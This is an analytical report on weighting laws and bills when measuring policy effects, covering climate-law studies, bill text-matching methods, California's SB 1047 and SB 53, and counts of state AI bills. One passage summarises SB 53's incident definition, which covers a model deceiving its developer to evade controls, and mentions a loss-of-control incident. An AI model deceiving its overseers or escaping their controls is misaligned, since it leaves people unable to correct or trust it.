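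Each law a country passed in the previous three years is associated with a cut of about 0.78% in its emissions per unit of GDP, and each older law with a cut of about 1.79%. The estimates account for factors including income, weather, the rule of law, permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. They imply that a country with two recent laws and five older ones would have emitted about 11% more without those laws.

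The best evidence for raw counts comes from climate laws. Simply counting them helped predict emissions, even though they ranged from carbon taxes to vague strategies. By 2016, the laws were cutting CO₂ emissions by an estimated 5.9 billion tonnes a year, more than the US emitted.

Eskander and Fankhauser also weighted each law by its country's rule-of-law score, from 0 to 1, in the year it passed, as a stand-in for how well the government implements its laws. In a separate test, they split parliamentary acts from executive orders.

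| Type of law | Long-term cut in CO₂ per unit of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Average law | 1.79% |
| Law in a country with a rule-of-law score of 0.9 | 2.43% |
| Law in a country with a score of 0.5 | 1.35% |
| Law in a country with a score of 0.1 | 0.27% |
| Parliamentary act | 2.49% |
| Executive order | 0.34%, not statistically significant |

The researchers built the ninefold gap between strong and weak rule of law into the model by multiplying each law by the rule-of-law score, so the gap is not independent evidence for weighting by implementation. The weighted version explained 21.4% of the variation in emissions within countries, the same as the plain count. Separating acts from orders raised the figure slightly, to 22.5%. The data give some support for discounting executive orders, but don't show that the rule-of-law weights are better than equal ones.

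The estimates could also be too high. Countries may pass climate laws in the same years that voters grow more concerned about the environment or cheap gas replaces coal, and the estimates would then include some emissions cuts that the laws didn't cause. Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the time lags and the detail in the laws make a spurious link unlikely, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their database also keeps only the latest version of each law. For example, Australia repealed its Clean Energy Act in 2014, and the repeal replaced the earlier entry. The average may therefore not reflect the effect of laws that did not survive.

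In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) first searched 41 countries for sudden drops in CO₂ from buildings, electricity, industry or transport, compared with similar countries. They then searched a database of about 1,500 policies for one that a government had adopted or tightened within two years before or after each drop. They included policies that came after a drop because companies may have acted early, and policies that came before it because some take time to work.

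The study found only 69 large drops in emissions, averaging 19.4%, and could match 63 to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched drops coincided with two or more policies, so the result doesn't mean that 63 of the 1,500 policies worked. In the UK, for example, emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after a minimum carbon price began in 2013. Earlier research attributed most of the fall to the carbon price, but the government had also tightened pollution standards, supported renewable energy and announced the end of coal power.

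Policy combinations often did better than single policies. Bans and phase-outs in buildings were associated with emissions drops of about 32% as part of a mix, but only about 13% alone. Taxes were the main exception and often worked well alone, but the effect of pricing still depends on its level and setting. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) notes that carbon pricing has not consistently cut electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because prices were too low.

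These results can be consistent with an average effect for every law. Stechemesser and colleagues could detect only drops of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case. If every law cut emissions by exactly 1.79%, the first study would find a clear average effect and the second would find nothing. The average would also be close to 1.79% if nine laws out of 100 cut emissions by 19.4% and the rest did almost nothing. The second method can also miss gradual effects, because it detects sudden breaks and treats steady changes as part of a country's trend. The two studies also measure different things, since a 19.4% drop in a sector that produces a fifth of a country's emissions is a national drop of only about 4%.

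The totals are harder to reconcile. Stechemesser and colleagues put the combined reduction from the large drops at 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO₂, less than a third of the savings that Eskander and Fankhauser estimated for 2016 alone. The two studies cover different countries and years, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But a gap this wide suggests that small and gradual effects add up to a great deal, or that Eskander and Fankhauser credit laws with cuts that had other causes, and both may well be true.

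Giving laws equal weight may be tolerable when the aim is a rough total across a thousand climate laws. It is much riskier with three or four AI laws, because one strong statute or one failure would change the result.

### Frontier AI laws so far

Almost nothing is public about how California's SB 53 has worked since it took effect. The act exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without company names, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the office has received, if any. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalties.

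A low number of reports would be hard to interpret because the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face hack, since a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

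In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. It can also demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. No fine or order under these powers appears to be public, which is unsurprising so soon after they took effect. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay other parts of the AI Act, so postponement is not limited to the United States. New York's and Illinois's laws have no enforcement record because neither takes effect until January 2027.

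Information on staff and budgets is just as scarce. Neither California office appears to have published how many people work on SB 53. There seem to be no public figures on how much New York and Illinois will collect from developers to run their laws, or how many people they will hire. The Commission's AI Office has other jobs, such as promoting AI research, so its total headcount would overstate the number of people who supervise frontier developers.

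SB 53 should work better than Local Law 144 for the duties that outsiders can see, because it applies to only a handful of large developers and any journalist can check whether one of them has published a safety framework. Null compliance could still arise near the compute threshold, where outsiders often can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has never trained a model above the threshold.

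High compliance would not make c high, however, because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Reporting incidents is closer to a new duty, so c could be much higher for it. But if a company fails to report an incident, the state may learn of it only from an employee or a journalist, and the summary due in 2027 will include only the incidents that someone reported.

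## What a vetoed or failed bill can still change

A count of enacted laws gives a dead bill a weight of zero. But a bill can affect policy after it dies, in at least four ways:

- Legislators copy its text into another bill that becomes law.
- It gets people used to an idea, which they adopt years later in a different form.
- Companies change their own practices to make the bill look unnecessary.
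- Opponents organise against it and stay organised, which can weaken later laws.

Opposition of this kind can give a failed bill a negative weight. Copied text is the easiest effect to measure because a computer can search for it.

### Text that becomes law inside another bill

In 2009 a six-page bill, HR 3590, proposed mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces. The Senate then replaced its contents with health-care reform, and it became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. Official records still list Charles Rangel, who sponsored the mortgage bill, as the law's sponsor, although he played little part in the health-care reform.

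Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for the real origins of the act's provisions. They split every version of every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into a total of 119,704 sections and searched for pairs with matching language. Of the 7.2 billion possible pairs, they fully compared only the 1.6 million that shared several runs of ten words.

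They then scored each pair with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which geneticists developed to compare DNA. It starts from a shared passage and works outwards, adding 2 points for each matching character and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. If one text contains words that the other lacks, it subtracts 5 points plus half a point per character in the gap. Two sections can therefore score highly even when a drafter has changed some words or added a paragraph.

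Three people read 3,400 matched passages to find out what score indicates a shared policy idea. They counted an idea as shared only if both passages gave someone substantially the same legal power or duty, and they excluded boilerplate such as routine reporting clauses. The best cut-off was a score of 1,046, equivalent to an unbroken match of 523 characters, or roughly 90 words. With this cut-off, the program found 97% of the shared ideas in the test, but only 65% of the pairs it flagged actually shared an idea. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, so the researchers improved the boilerplate filter before running the full analysis.

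Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Every Republican in Congress opposed the act, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills. The part on nursing home transparency matched a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley. A section giving mothers break time at work to express breast milk matched a failed bill from two Democrats, one of whom, Carolyn Maloney, publicly claimed the provision as theirs.

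Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied legislative hitchhikers, bills that fail on their own but become law inside another bill. They searched two decades of bills for ones that had been inserted in full into a law of the same Congress. According to their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, about half of all bills that become law do so as hitchhikers. Counting them doubles the number of members with at least one success.

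Most bills fail even when hitchhikers are counted as successes. According to the summary, a typical Congress has 10,000 bills and about 300 laws. If hitchhikers add another 300 successes, the share of bills that succeed rises from 3% to 6%. A researcher could reasonably double the average weight of an introduced bill to reflect this, but the weight would still be very small. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the study left out bills whose text passed only in part or in a later Congress.

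Matching text also doesn't prove influence. Two legislators may have copied the same lobbyist's draft, or the failed bill may have copied the one that passed. The Affordable Care Act is unusual because HR 3590 contained no health reform until late 2009, so the earlier bills could not have copied it. Most laws have a published draft months before they pass, so a failed bill could have copied that draft. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes.

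Even when a failed bill's influence is clear, the credit can be hard to divide. In 2001 members of Congress introduced ten bills on a moratorium on internet taxes, according to *The Network of Proposed Bills in Congress Reveals both Productivity and Idleness* by Ryan, Sokhey and Wojcik. A House subcommittee merged large parts of two of them into one bill, which became law. A raw count shows ten bills, nine of which failed, for a single policy with many contributors.

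### Credit for absorbed text

The Legislative Effectiveness Score rates members of Congress by how far their bills advance. Since the Congress of 2021–23, it has also credited members whose text becomes law in a colleague's bill. The Center for Effective Lawmaking made the change because Congress now passes fewer laws, but more of them are huge packages assembled from many members' proposals.

The Center detects copying with 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words. It compares the sets of 5-grams in two texts, A and B, using Jaccard similarity:

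J = number of 5-grams in both A and B ÷ number of 5-grams in either

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no five-word run in common score 0. When one text is much longer than the other, the score is low even if the longer text contains all of the shorter one. For example, if a bill with 400 distinct 5-grams is copied word for word into a law with 40,000, J is only 0.01. That is presumably why the Center also uses rules about bill length, along with rules about introduction dates and companion bills.

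An absorbed bill gets credit for action beyond committee, for passage and for becoming law, even if no committee considered it. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bill chamber, the bill's total would rise from 0.001 to about 0.069, almost as much as the 0.074 for a bill that became law under its own name. Don Bacon, a Republican representative from Nebraska, introduced 59 bills in the Congress of 2023–25, and none became law on its own. He still ranked near the top of his party because so much of the text of his bills passed in other bills.

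The new scores correlate closely with scores calculated the old way:

| Congress | House | Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–23 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2023–25 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Squaring these figures shows that the old scores account for about 80% of the variation in the new House scores and about 95% in the Senate's. So the old method ranked most lawmakers tolerably well, though it could be badly wrong about someone like Bacon. The correlations are much weaker evidence about bills, because both versions of the score share most of their components, and because the rankings would stay the same even if hitchhiking doubled every member's successful bills.

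Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, use a score that also credits amendments and cosponsorship. They estimate that women in the minority party are about 69% as productive as men in the majority on this score, compared with 19% on the Legislative Effectiveness Score. How much a failed bill seems to matter therefore depends partly on how many routes into law a researcher counts.

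### Shared text among AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used text matching to compare 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with model bills written by outside groups. One model bill came from Workday, which sells human-resources software, and another from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

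A handful of bills each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, and one of them, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was very similar to it. Bills resembling Workday's model bill were much less common in 2025 than in 2024. Model bills matter for weighting AI bills because two state bills with identical paragraphs may both have copied a company's draft, without either influencing the other.

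The study could also miss some AI proposals that became law inside other bills. Pham and colleagues excluded about 89 budget bills, which are a natural place to insert a provision that can't pass alone. They also trimmed the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI keywords, leaving on average 23% of each text. These choices were sensible for sorting bills by theme, but they make the sample less useful for counting proposals that passed this way.

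### Ideas that wait, threats and opposition

Later bills can reuse an idea in different words, and text matching then misses the connection. In 1993, Republicans in Congress proposed requiring people to buy health insurance, as an alternative to President Clinton's health plan. Massachusetts adopted the idea in 2006, and it became a central part of the Affordable Care Act in 2010. A search limited to bills from 2009 and 2010 could not have traced it back to 1993.

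In *Political Innovation in America* (1984), the political scientist Nelson Polsby called this slow process incubation. Incubated policies spend years in failed bills, hearings and expert reports until a politician needs a ready-made solution, while other policies go from proposal to law in months, usually in response to an emergency. For example, Congress rejected several versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, before passing it in 1965.

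John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that flow mostly independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have drafted, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law becomes possible when all three meet, during a short period that Kingdon calls a policy window. A failed bill can matter because it leaves a finished draft and people who know the objections to it. On this theory, the bill's weight depends on whether a window opens later, which its author can't control.

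Companies may also respond to a bill before it passes. Suppose a law would cost a company C, and voluntary measures costing V would lower the law's chance of passing from q₀ to q₁. The measures pay for themselves if

(q₀ − q₁) × C > V

If a law would cost a company $50 million and voluntary measures would cut its chance of passing from 30% to 10%, the company should be willing to spend up to $10 million on them. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found evidence of this behavior among US manufacturers. Companies reduced their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Such measures may benefit the public without the cost of a law, or they may deliver less than the law would have.

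The same calculation explains organised opposition, because a company that expects to lose $50 million can also spend its $10 million on lobbying. Once it has hired lobbyists and joined a coalition, fighting the next bill costs less.

### SB 1047 as legislators passed it

California's SB 1047 is a test case for all of these effects because it nearly became law and its successors are public. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model, including writing a safety and security protocol and building the ability to shut the model down completely.

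SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and modified versions that cost $10 million or more to modify, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The earlier version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* had no such cost test. The vetoed bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks, or harms of similar gravity. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

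AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, a new regulatory board, and the CalCompute cluster, which later reappeared in SB 53. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could have sued. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

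The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to the website California Compute. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives that vote as 49–15, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. Both totals were below the 54 votes the Assembly would have needed to override a veto.

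Supporters mostly argued that the bill required little that was new. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. In August, legislators made many of the changes Anthropic had asked for. They removed criminal penalties for false statements and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

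OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Representative Nancy Pelosi warned that it would harm innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that it would damage academic research and open-source AI, in which developers let anyone download and modify a model. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers or foresee everything that others will do with them. The final text partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown capability only for models the developer controlled. But the duty of reasonable care still exposed developers to lawsuits over what other people did with their models.

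### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives his main objection, which was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks they posed. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his related complaint that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

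He remained open to state regulation. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" but had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", according to the news site Legal Dive.

Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line rebuttal by a supporter of the bill, argues that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That describes the protocol fairly but understates the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have let a court find that a company's policy was not good enough.

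Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that focusing on the largest models would create a false sense of security. That is hard to accept as the full explanation for his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models and companies. The bigger difference between the bills is that SB 53 doesn't hold developers to a standard of care. This suggests that liability mattered more to the outcome than his veto message implies, though the industry's opposition or a year of further evidence could also have changed his mind.

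### From the veto to three state laws

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their final report, in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and supported incident reporting, third-party checks and protections for whistleblowers.

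Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, at first reviving only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute from his vetoed bill. In July, after the experts reported, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, contrasting the bill's disclosure duties with the more prescriptive mandates of the vetoed bill.

The table compares the two bills and shows where the clauses California dropped have since appeared in the frontier laws of New York and Illinois.

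| Clause | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size test | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Above 10^26; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53; New York's first version used computing cost |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
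| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releases with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | New York's first version only |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million; first $10 million, then $30 million in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees | Illinois, for employees |
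| Checks on cloud-computing customers | Yes | No | No |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if funded | No |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plan and reporting requirements but dropped nearly everything that would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough. Its penalties are easier to trigger, though, because the state can penalise a large developer just for failing to file a report, whereas SB 1047's large penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat.

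Some provisions that California dropped seem to have reappeared in New York's RAISE Act. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same limits as in the first version of the RAISE Act. That version also banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act in the state Senate, told TechCrunch in June 2025 that he had designed it to avoid the harm to startups and academics that critics had feared from SB 1047.

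The 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence because European privacy law already used the same period for reporting data breaches. Illinois's audits could likewise have come from SB 1047, the experts' report or ordinary practice in finance.

The studies of hitchhikers would not count SB 1047 as a success, because SB 53 passed in a later session. A program that compared the two bills would probably find the longest match in their CalCompute sections, which are worded very similarly. The CalCompute section has no effect until the legislature funds it, so the amount of copied text would be a poor measure of what the vetoed bill achieved.

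### What might have passed anyway

SB 1047 probably drew attention to AI safety despite being vetoed, since both its supporters and the governor who vetoed it said so. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement from the bill's backers at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, goes further and credits the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. The backers issued the statement on the day of the veto, before any successor existed, and had an obvious interest in presenting the defeat as progress.

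The link to SB 53 is also well documented. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group, whose report led to the amendments that gave SB 53 most of its content. Even so, others might have written a similar law without SB 1047, because the ideas for a disclosure law were widely available by late 2024. SB 1047 itself drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The European Union had adopted its AI Act before the California vote, and several developers had already published safety frameworks.

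There is little sign that the threat of SB 1047 changed what AI companies did. In his statement on the veto, Wiener argued that the debate had forced the major companies to be specific about the protections they could offer. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Several, including Meta, did so around that deadline, months after the veto. The prospect of another bill may have helped, but the Seoul promise is a simpler explanation.

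The evidence of organised opposition is stronger. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley. Within a year of the veto, there was a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. The industry also lobbied for federal preemption of state AI laws, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53.

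But these companies had other reasons to organise. Colorado had passed an AI act in May 2024, and when OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, it cited the hundreds of AI bills then pending. SB 1047 may even have softened the opposition to SB 53 by making a law based on disclosure look moderate. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with this, though one company's statement isn't enough to confirm it.

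How much credit the vetoed SB 1047 should get for SB 53 is disputed, and it depends on how soon a law would have passed without SB 1047 and how strong that law would have been. Suppose SB 53 has an effect of 1 unit a year over a ten-year period, for a total of 10. If the same law would have passed two years later without SB 1047, its total over that period would have been 8, so SB 1047 gets a credit of 2. If the later law would also have been 50% stronger, its total would have been 12, and the credit is −2. The credit is zero if the later law would have been 25% stronger.

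A law that much stronger is quite possible, since an annual audit alone might make up the difference. But a governor who worried about driving AI companies away would have had to sign it, and legislators removed the audits from SB 53 even though the experts supported third-party checks. A later law of about the same strength therefore seems more likely. On these invented numbers, SB 1047 would get about a fifth of SB 53's weight, and a researcher who adds that to a total should subtract it from SB 53's weight to avoid counting it twice. The estimate would fall to zero if a similar law would have passed in 2025 without SB 1047, and could rise well above a fifth if New York and Illinois would not have acted without California.

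## How much AI legislation concerns catastrophic risk

SB 1047 and the frontier laws that followed it are well known but make up a tiny part of what US legislatures do about AI. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. In 2024 they introduced 634 and enacted 99. The number of bills grew by 91% and the number of laws by 45%, so using bills to measure the growth of AI law would give about twice the true rate.

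The figures for 2026 are still incomplete. Goodwin's count of more than 1,500 bills covers only proposals. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU) had found 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, an article by the center's director in Tech Policy Press (Brennen, 2026).

### Why trackers disagree

Several organisations count state AI bills, and their totals for 2025 differ. Poynter (2025) reports the totals from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) reports those from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

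| Who counted | Up to | Bills | Laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSL | June 2025 | More than 1,000 | At least 75 |
| IAPP | July 2025 | 56 | 6 |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| NYU | End of 2025 | Not given | 159 |

Apart from the IAPP's, the totals for bills are close together, but the totals for laws differ widely. Vanderbilt's researchers had found 219 laws by August, about 50% more than MultiState found in the whole year.

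Budgets may explain some of this. States have to pass budgets, and a broad keyword search will include a budget if one line pays for a university course on AI. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) collected 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025, and 43 of them were budget or appropriations laws. Including budgets raises a tracker's count of laws by a much larger proportion than its count of bills.

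The IAPP's total is so low because it includes only bills that apply to private organisations and aren't limited to one sector. The NYU researchers counted 37 laws about data centres in 2025, which they keep separate from AI laws. Including them would raise the year's total from 159 to 196.

Companion bills are another source of disagreement. Hayden lists New York's RAISE Act under two bill numbers, S 6953B and A 6453, while the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) gives only the Assembly number. Software that merged lists like these by bill number could easily count the act twice.

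Bills can also carry over from one year to the next. Most states run two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so a bill introduced in January 2025 may still be pending in 2026. Vanderbilt's total covers bills that were active in 2025, while MultiState's covers bills that lawmakers introduced that year. Adding up active bills for 2025 and 2026 would count some of them twice. If Goodwin's figure includes carried-over bills, they could account for part of the apparent growth to 1,500.

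### The total as an argument

Supporters of federal preemption have cited these totals as evidence of a "patchwork" in which companies face different and possibly conflicting rules in every state. In March 2025, when OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, 781 state AI bills were pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). By the summer, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the usual figure had become 1,000. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an explainer from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses that figure. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote that states had proposed more than 1,000 "AI laws", some of which would impose significant costs on out-of-state companies.

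The argument continued after the moratorium failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Hayden, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks cited "1,200" bills in March 2026 and complained that the states were "going in fifty different directions".

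Most bills fail. Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, used MultiState's count from November 2025, when states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. In his own collection, 33 of 276 laws set rules for companies that develop or deploy AI, and those 33 came from just 12 states. He concluded that states were converging on similar concerns, such as transparency and child safety.

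Winters and Weiland, who oppose preemption, point out that nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds went before state legislatures in the previous year, so AI accounts for about 0.4% of the total. They also tested the claim that Democratic states were driving AI policy, and found that states Trump won in 2024 had 42% of the active bills but 62% of the signed laws. On those figures, about 30% of AI bills became law in Trump's states and 13% in the others, so a count of bills is a misleading guide to both the number of AI laws and their location.

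The patchwork argument is still reasonable, but it depends on the content of a few laws, and the total number of bills adds very little to it. Two large states with incompatible rules would be enough to create a patchwork. A serious bill also costs companies money even if it fails, because they need to track it and perhaps lobby against it.

Dean Ball, an early critic of SB 1047 who worked on technology policy in the Trump administration, similarly judged in *What's up with the States?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the figure of 1,000 bills was accurate but only several dozen were substantively regulatory. Many of the others ordered an agency to write a report or punished people who spread malicious deepfakes.

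Ball had changed his assessment by January 2026. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that there were now too many substantive bills for him to cover properly, and that they took several different approaches to the same subjects. If he is right, the share of AI bills that matter rose between 2025 and 2026, and a discount based on the 2025 bills would be too steep for later ones.

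### From a thousand bills to a few dozen

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the 1,000 bills during the moratorium debate. He had first asked, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of them were distinct, how demanding they were and how many had passed. He then looked through the bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses. He reached these rough conclusions:

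- about 40% of the bills were not really about AI;
- about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers;
- about 80% of state bills do not become law.

Of 1,000 bills, the first step leaves 600 and the second leaves 60. If a fifth of those 60 passed, 12 would become law.

The last step is the weakest because Adler's 80% failure rate is for state bills in general. Bills that regulate AI companies may fail more often because companies fight them. AI bills as a whole fail at about Adler's rate or a little above it, 79% in Vanderbilt's data and 88% in MultiState's.

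The second step is sensitive to small errors. If 93% of the genuine AI bills set no requirements for developers, 42 bills remain instead of 60, and if 87% set none, 78 remain. The count also depends on what "really about AI" means. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to include a bill on deepfake pornography, which changes a criminal law because of what AI can do.

Separately from this calculation, Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier AI development. This upper limit covers more than catastrophic risk. For instance, a bill that made developers disclose their training data would matter to every frontier company but do little about bioweapons or loss of control.

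Ball counted far fewer bills. When he wrote in 2025, he knew of only two that focused on catastrophic harms from frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He may have missed some, but his count does not necessarily contradict another writer's count of up to 40 for the same year.

### The Future of Privacy Forum's count

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, gives a more detailed breakdown. It tracks 210 bills from 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It excludes bills that mention AI only in passing, change criminal law, or deal with subjects such as elections, housing and public education. It includes bills on government use of AI if they were likely to impose requirements on private vendors.

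They also sorted the NCSL's list of 1,033 AI bills for 2025 by subject. The largest groups were health (13.3%), government use (12.5%), education (10.6%) and private-sector use (10.5%), and no labelled category was for frontier models or catastrophic risk. The University of Florida Public Utility Center (2026) found a similar pattern in its own preliminary data, where the most common theme was public bodies' use of AI (223 bills), followed by consumer protection, transparency, child safety, and deepfakes and biometrics.

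Gluck and colleagues also divided the NCSL's bills by whether they placed obligations on industry, and found that 295 did and 685 did not. The published share of 30.1% is based on these 980 bills and leaves out the other 53 of the 1,033. The share would be 28.6% if none of the missing bills placed obligations on industry and 33.7% if all of them did. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but in either case most of the bills placed no obligations on industry.

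The definition of a relevant bill makes a larger difference to the count. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite 589 private-sector bills for 2025, twice the number Gluck and colleagues found with industry obligations and more than five times the roughly 108 they categorized as private-sector use.

Gluck and colleagues sorted the 210 bills they followed closely into categories, and 2.9% is the share for "frontier/foundation", meaning bills about the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. That share is probably seven bills, because the percentages appear to be out of 239 rather than 210. All the published shares fit whole numbers out of 239, but they don't all fit 210. The smallest, for finance, is 0.4%, while one bill in 210 is 0.5%. The most likely explanation is that some bills belong to more than one category, so that 210 bills have about 239 labels.

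Seven bills are 3.3% of the 210 and 0.7% of the NCSL's 1,033. Some bills on catastrophic risk may be in a different category, "AI safety", which covers measures such as safety testing, published safety protocols and whistleblower protection. That category has 5.4% of the labels, or 13 bills. If no bill were in both categories, the total would be 20, which is 9.5% of the 210 and 1.9% of the 1,033. But some bills are probably in both, and not every safety bill concerns mass casualties. A fair estimate is therefore that about 1% of the AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 concerned catastrophic risk, and only a very broad definition would raise the share to 2%.

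### Frontier laws among the enacted laws

The NYU count includes 159 AI laws that states enacted in 2025. Two of them (1.3%), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks.

No other state joined them in the first half of 2026. Brennen's 109 laws include a Connecticut measure that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but it does not require those companies to assess risks or report incidents, so it should probably get only a fraction of a frontier law's weight.

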